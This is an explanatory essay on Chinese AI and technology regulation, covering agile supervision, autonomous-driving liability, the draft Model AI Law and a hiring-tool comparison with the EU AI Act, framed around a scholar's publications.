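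Later in 2023, Chen and Xu Wei published "Regulating Agile Supervision" in the journal *Governance Studies*. The article concerns open finance, in which a bank passes a customer's data to another company, such as a lender or a budgeting app. Sharing the data can help someone with a good payment record get a cheaper loan, but each transfer adds a company that could leak or misuse the data.

"Agile supervision" is agile governance applied by a supervising agency. Agile governance means regulating through quick, limited measures that the regulator adjusts as a technology and its risks become clearer. The World Economic Forum promoted the term in 2018, and Xue Lan took a leading part in developing the idea at Tsinghua. In 2019 he and Zhao Jing, who later wrote with Chen about courts and policy information, proposed it as a way to regulate emerging industries, with regulators stepping in early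 but lightly. The same year, the national committee on AI governance that Xue chairs made it one of its eight principles. Shanghai's 2022 regulation on the AI industry also uses the term.

The title of Chen and Xu's article presents agile supervision as something that itself needs regulating and includes the phrase "improvement paths", so they presumably want to keep the flexibility and put legal limits on it. Suppose a financial regulator hears of a data leak and tells banks the same day to stop sharing data with lending apps. The regulator can withdraw the order the next week, but a lender that did nothing wrong has lost its business overnight. Administrative law would normally require the regulator to have a legal basis for the order and to give reasons, and the lender would want an end date and a chance to object.

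In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, Liu Quan (2022) worked out similar limits for "inclusive and prudent" regulation, a closely related Chinese policy. Since 2020, a State Council regulation has required agencies to take this approach to new technologies and industries. Liu supports it because new businesses need time and room for trial and error, but he warns that flexible regulation easily becomes unpredictable. He proposes opening up agencies' decision-making procedures, using trials, tolerating some mistakes by both companies and officials, and strengthening oversight. Tolerating officials' mistakes is the most debatable of these proposals, because it may encourage a cautious agency to try something new but also removes a reason to be careful.

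Courts can review only some of what regulators do. A Chinese company can sue over a decision that affects it, but not over a ministry's general rule. It can ask the court to examine lower-level guidance, but only as part of a suit over a particular decision. If an agency rewrites its guidance every few months, the judgment may concern a version that no longer applies.

### Autonomous driving

In 2025, Chen and Liu Yuchen published "How to Govern Autonomous Driving?" in the *Zhejiang Academic Journal*. Its subtitle refers to how the driving functions are realised, the ethical challenges and the systems of governance.

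These subjects are related because responsibility for an accident depends on how much of the driving the car does. If the car only helps with steering and braking, the driver still has to watch the road. More automated cars drive themselves in some conditions and signal a person to take over in others. If the signal comes two seconds before a crash, it seems unfair to blame the person, but the manufacturer may answer that no system could have given more warning. If the car has no driver, only the owner, the operator or the manufacturer could be responsible.

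The manufacturer of an autonomous car must decide how cautiously the car drives, for example how much room it leaves a cyclist. This is a more ordinary problem than the one philosophers have written a great deal about, in which the car must choose whom to hit. The manufacturer's decision applies to every car it sells, whereas human drivers decide only for themselves, so regulators have more reason to ask who made the choice and why.

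Chinese cities have answered some of these questions ahead of the national legislature. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation makes the driver liable if there is one, and otherwise the owner or manager, who can claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which local pilots gradually become national standards. Their two cases are autonomous driving and financial AI, which are close to the two fields Chen chose. A local trial limits the damage from a bad rule, but a rule that works in one city may not suit another, and a manufacturer that sells nationally has to follow several sets of rules in the meantime.

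### The Model AI Law

The Model AI Law is the most ambitious of these projects, and Chen's part in it is the hardest to identify. Its first-named author is Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its drafters released version 1.0 in August 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0's drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

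*Legal Daily* reported that Version 3.0 first appeared on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's association for cyber and information law. Chen is a council member of the association. The multilingual edition followed in June and lists 30 authors. Chen comes third only because the names after Zhou's are in alphabetical order. Neither edition's author list shows who wrote which article, so there is no basis for crediting any provision to him.

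China's existing AI rules mostly deal with one technology or use at a time, while the Model AI Law would cover AI as a whole. Version 1.0 has seven chapters, according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)*. A chapter on supporting AI follows the general principles and comes before the chapters on management systems and on the obligations of developers and providers. The remaining chapters deal with wider governance, legal responsibility and supplementary matters.

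#### Licences and the regulator

The draft Model AI Law is built around a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a licence. Those not on the list need only registration, so the provider informs the regulator but does not wait for permission. China already uses negative lists for market access, where companies may enter any line of business that the government has not listed as closed or restricted. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and version 3.0 both keep the negative list for AI.

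The severity of the Model AI Law depends heavily on who writes the list and how. A short list would let the regulator concentrate on a few dangerous uses and tell everyone else that they can go ahead, while a long one would make the law a general licensing system, under which companies could not launch until officials agreed. A 2026 essay in a Hong Kong journal, *中國人工智能立法*, objects to building AI law around lists of risks at all, because such a law may not fit what the technology can do at each stage of its development.

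The draft would also create a dedicated AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China now takes the lead, while the industry ministry, the market regulator, the police and others each handle their own part. A single regulator could give companies consistent answers and build up technical staff, which version 3.0 emphasises. It would also take powers from existing agencies, which do not give them up easily, as the ministries' dispute over public-private partnerships showed.

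#### Duties and liability

The draft sets separate obligations for developers, who build AI, and providers, who offer it to others. Legal 500 adds that it has different duties for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. A practical reason is that a fault in a foundation model can spread to thousands of products, and the companies selling those products usually cannot see inside the model to find it.

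The main new liability provision in version 3.0 is a "safe harbour" for generative AI, which protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues connect it with cases where causation is uncertain or many parties contributed to the harm. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a thief, the cause could lie in the training data, the provider's settings or the user's question. With a safe harbour, a careful provider knows in advance what it has to do, but the person called a thief may have nobody to sue.

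Chinese courts have begun to address this problem without a statute. In the country's first case about an AI "hallucination", a confident false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product. Under Chinese law, a claim over a service generally requires proof of fault, while a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without fault.

#### Changes between versions

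Version 2.0 added detail on intellectual property and on open-source AI, whose code or model others can freely reuse, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported. Version 3.0 extended ethics review to the whole life of a system. It also introduced whistleblower protection and rights for end users, and offers small and medium-sized firms tax incentives and third-party evaluation.

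Another addition, a "policy adaptability assessment", would require the authorities to check whether new and existing rules suit the technology and its risks. This looks like agile governance turned into a legal duty. It could help remove outdated rules, or it could give agencies a reason to keep changing the rules.

#### The other scholars' draft

A separate group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published its own draft AI law on 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English. One of the drafters, Zheng Zhifeng, teaches at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, where Chen earned his first degrees, but Chen's publication list includes only the Model AI Law, not this draft.

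Zhang's draft puts special emphasis on "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). This is roughly AI that runs essential infrastructure, can seriously affect people's rights or serves as a very powerful foundation model. Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and Zhang's draft flexible and tiered, with more room for innovation. Most of them are also on version 3.0's author list, so "precautionary" is not a criticism from rivals. But they wrote before version 3.0 came out, and its safe harbour and help for small firms bring the two drafts somewhat closer.

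The drafters discuss their differences in public. Zhou and Zhang both contributed to a 2024 symposium, *人工智能法:必要性与可行性*. Its editors noted that most scholars now wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed considerably about its aims, structure and rules.

### A hiring tool under two laws

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores the applicants and writes a short summary of each. A bank uses it to choose 20 people out of 1,000 for interview.

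The EU's 2024 AI Act classes such a tool as high-risk. The software company must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the tool works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company checks its own compliance and registers the tool in an EU database, but does not need official permission to sell it. The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using it. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision. If the tool were also designed to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, the Act would forbid that function.

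The Act as adopted in 2024 set these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The proposal keeps hiring tools in the high-risk class. The ban on reading emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

Under version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, the result depends first on whether hiring tools are on the negative list. If they are, the software company needs a licence, which is stricter than anything the EU requires of this product. Otherwise, the company can start selling the tool once it has registered it. The first version left the regulator to write the list and update it regularly, so the regulator could add or remove hiring tools without a new statute. In the EU, hiring is listed in an annex to the AI Act, and the Commission can amend that annex only under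 conditions set by the Act.

The bank's position is clearer. *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong, 2025) quotes Version 3.0's definition of a user as a person or organisation that makes use of AI according to its capabilities and purpose. This describes the bank better than the applicant, who doesn't use the tool. The new rights for end users may therefore do little for the applicant, who has the most to lose. Existing Chinese law helps, because the Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them and refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

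The safe harbour for generative AI could cover only part of the tool. If the summary falsely says an applicant was dismissed for theft, the software company might claim protection because generative AI produced the error. If an ordinary scoring model marks down everyone over 50, the safe harbour would not obviously apply, although either error could lose an applicant the job.

### The case for agile rules and the objections

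People who favour agile rules mainly argue that nobody can foresee what AI will do. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls the EU's search for lasting rules a fantasy, because AI develops unexpected properties while lawmakers plan as if for an older kind of industry. A May 2026 commentary from Fudan University warns that a hurried statute may fail to keep up, and notes that the EU moved in 2025 to relax its restrictions on training data.

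China's first measures on generative AI are a good example of quick correction. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft that covered everything from development to the finished service. Kawashima (川島, 2025) recounts in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* that seven agencies issued a version much friendlier to innovation three months later. The final measures exempt research and development that is not open to the public. But the agencies made this correction before the measures took effect, after a public consultation that a slower lawmaker could also have held. The case is therefore weaker evidence for revising rules that companies already follow.

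In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) compare the EU's approach to a parent's control and the American one to a night watchman's care. They call a third type, found in both China and Britain, regulation by a partner. The comparison is attractive, though an agency, unlike most partners, can fine a company or withhold its licence. A company may comply with an informal request because it fears the next inspection, and such a request leaves little for a court to review.

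Companies also face less certainty. A company that launches an AI companion in China has to consider rules on generative AI from 2023, on labelling from September 2025, on ethics review from March 2026 and on human-like AI from July 2026. Each addresses a recognisable problem, but a small firm may struggle to follow them all. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national enforcement campaign that covered missed filings and poor labelling, among other things.

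Agile governance remains defensible despite these objections, since a detailed statute can be just as burdensome and harder to fix. But the objections support the idea in Chen and Xu's title. An agency can revise a rule quickly and still publish the change, give reasons and allow companies time to adapt. In an emergency it can act first and hear objections soon afterwards. Requiring the regulator to follow such a procedure whenever it changed the Model AI Law's negative list would make the list fairly predictable for companies, which would otherwise get little security from it.

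### National legislation and AI agents

China still had no general AI law in 2026. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft had appeared. *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (Xu, 2025) reports that the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under a new article 20, the state is to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. The article sets no detailed duties for companies, but it gives later AI rules a basis in statute, which matters to an administrative lawyer asking where an agency gets its power.

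The government has moved faster on AI agents, issuing guidelines for them in May 2026. Such guidelines normally set a direction for agencies and industry but do not bind companies as a statute would. Agents pose a harder version of the hiring tool's problems, because an agent might search for candidates, write to them and reject some before anyone at the bank has reviewed its work.

Chen names agents and EU law among his research interests. Tsinghua University's list of his publications and interviews, whose latest entries date from 2025, includes no publication on agents and no title that compares Chinese and EU rules on AI. His only long comparison of Chinese and European law remains his thesis on procurement.
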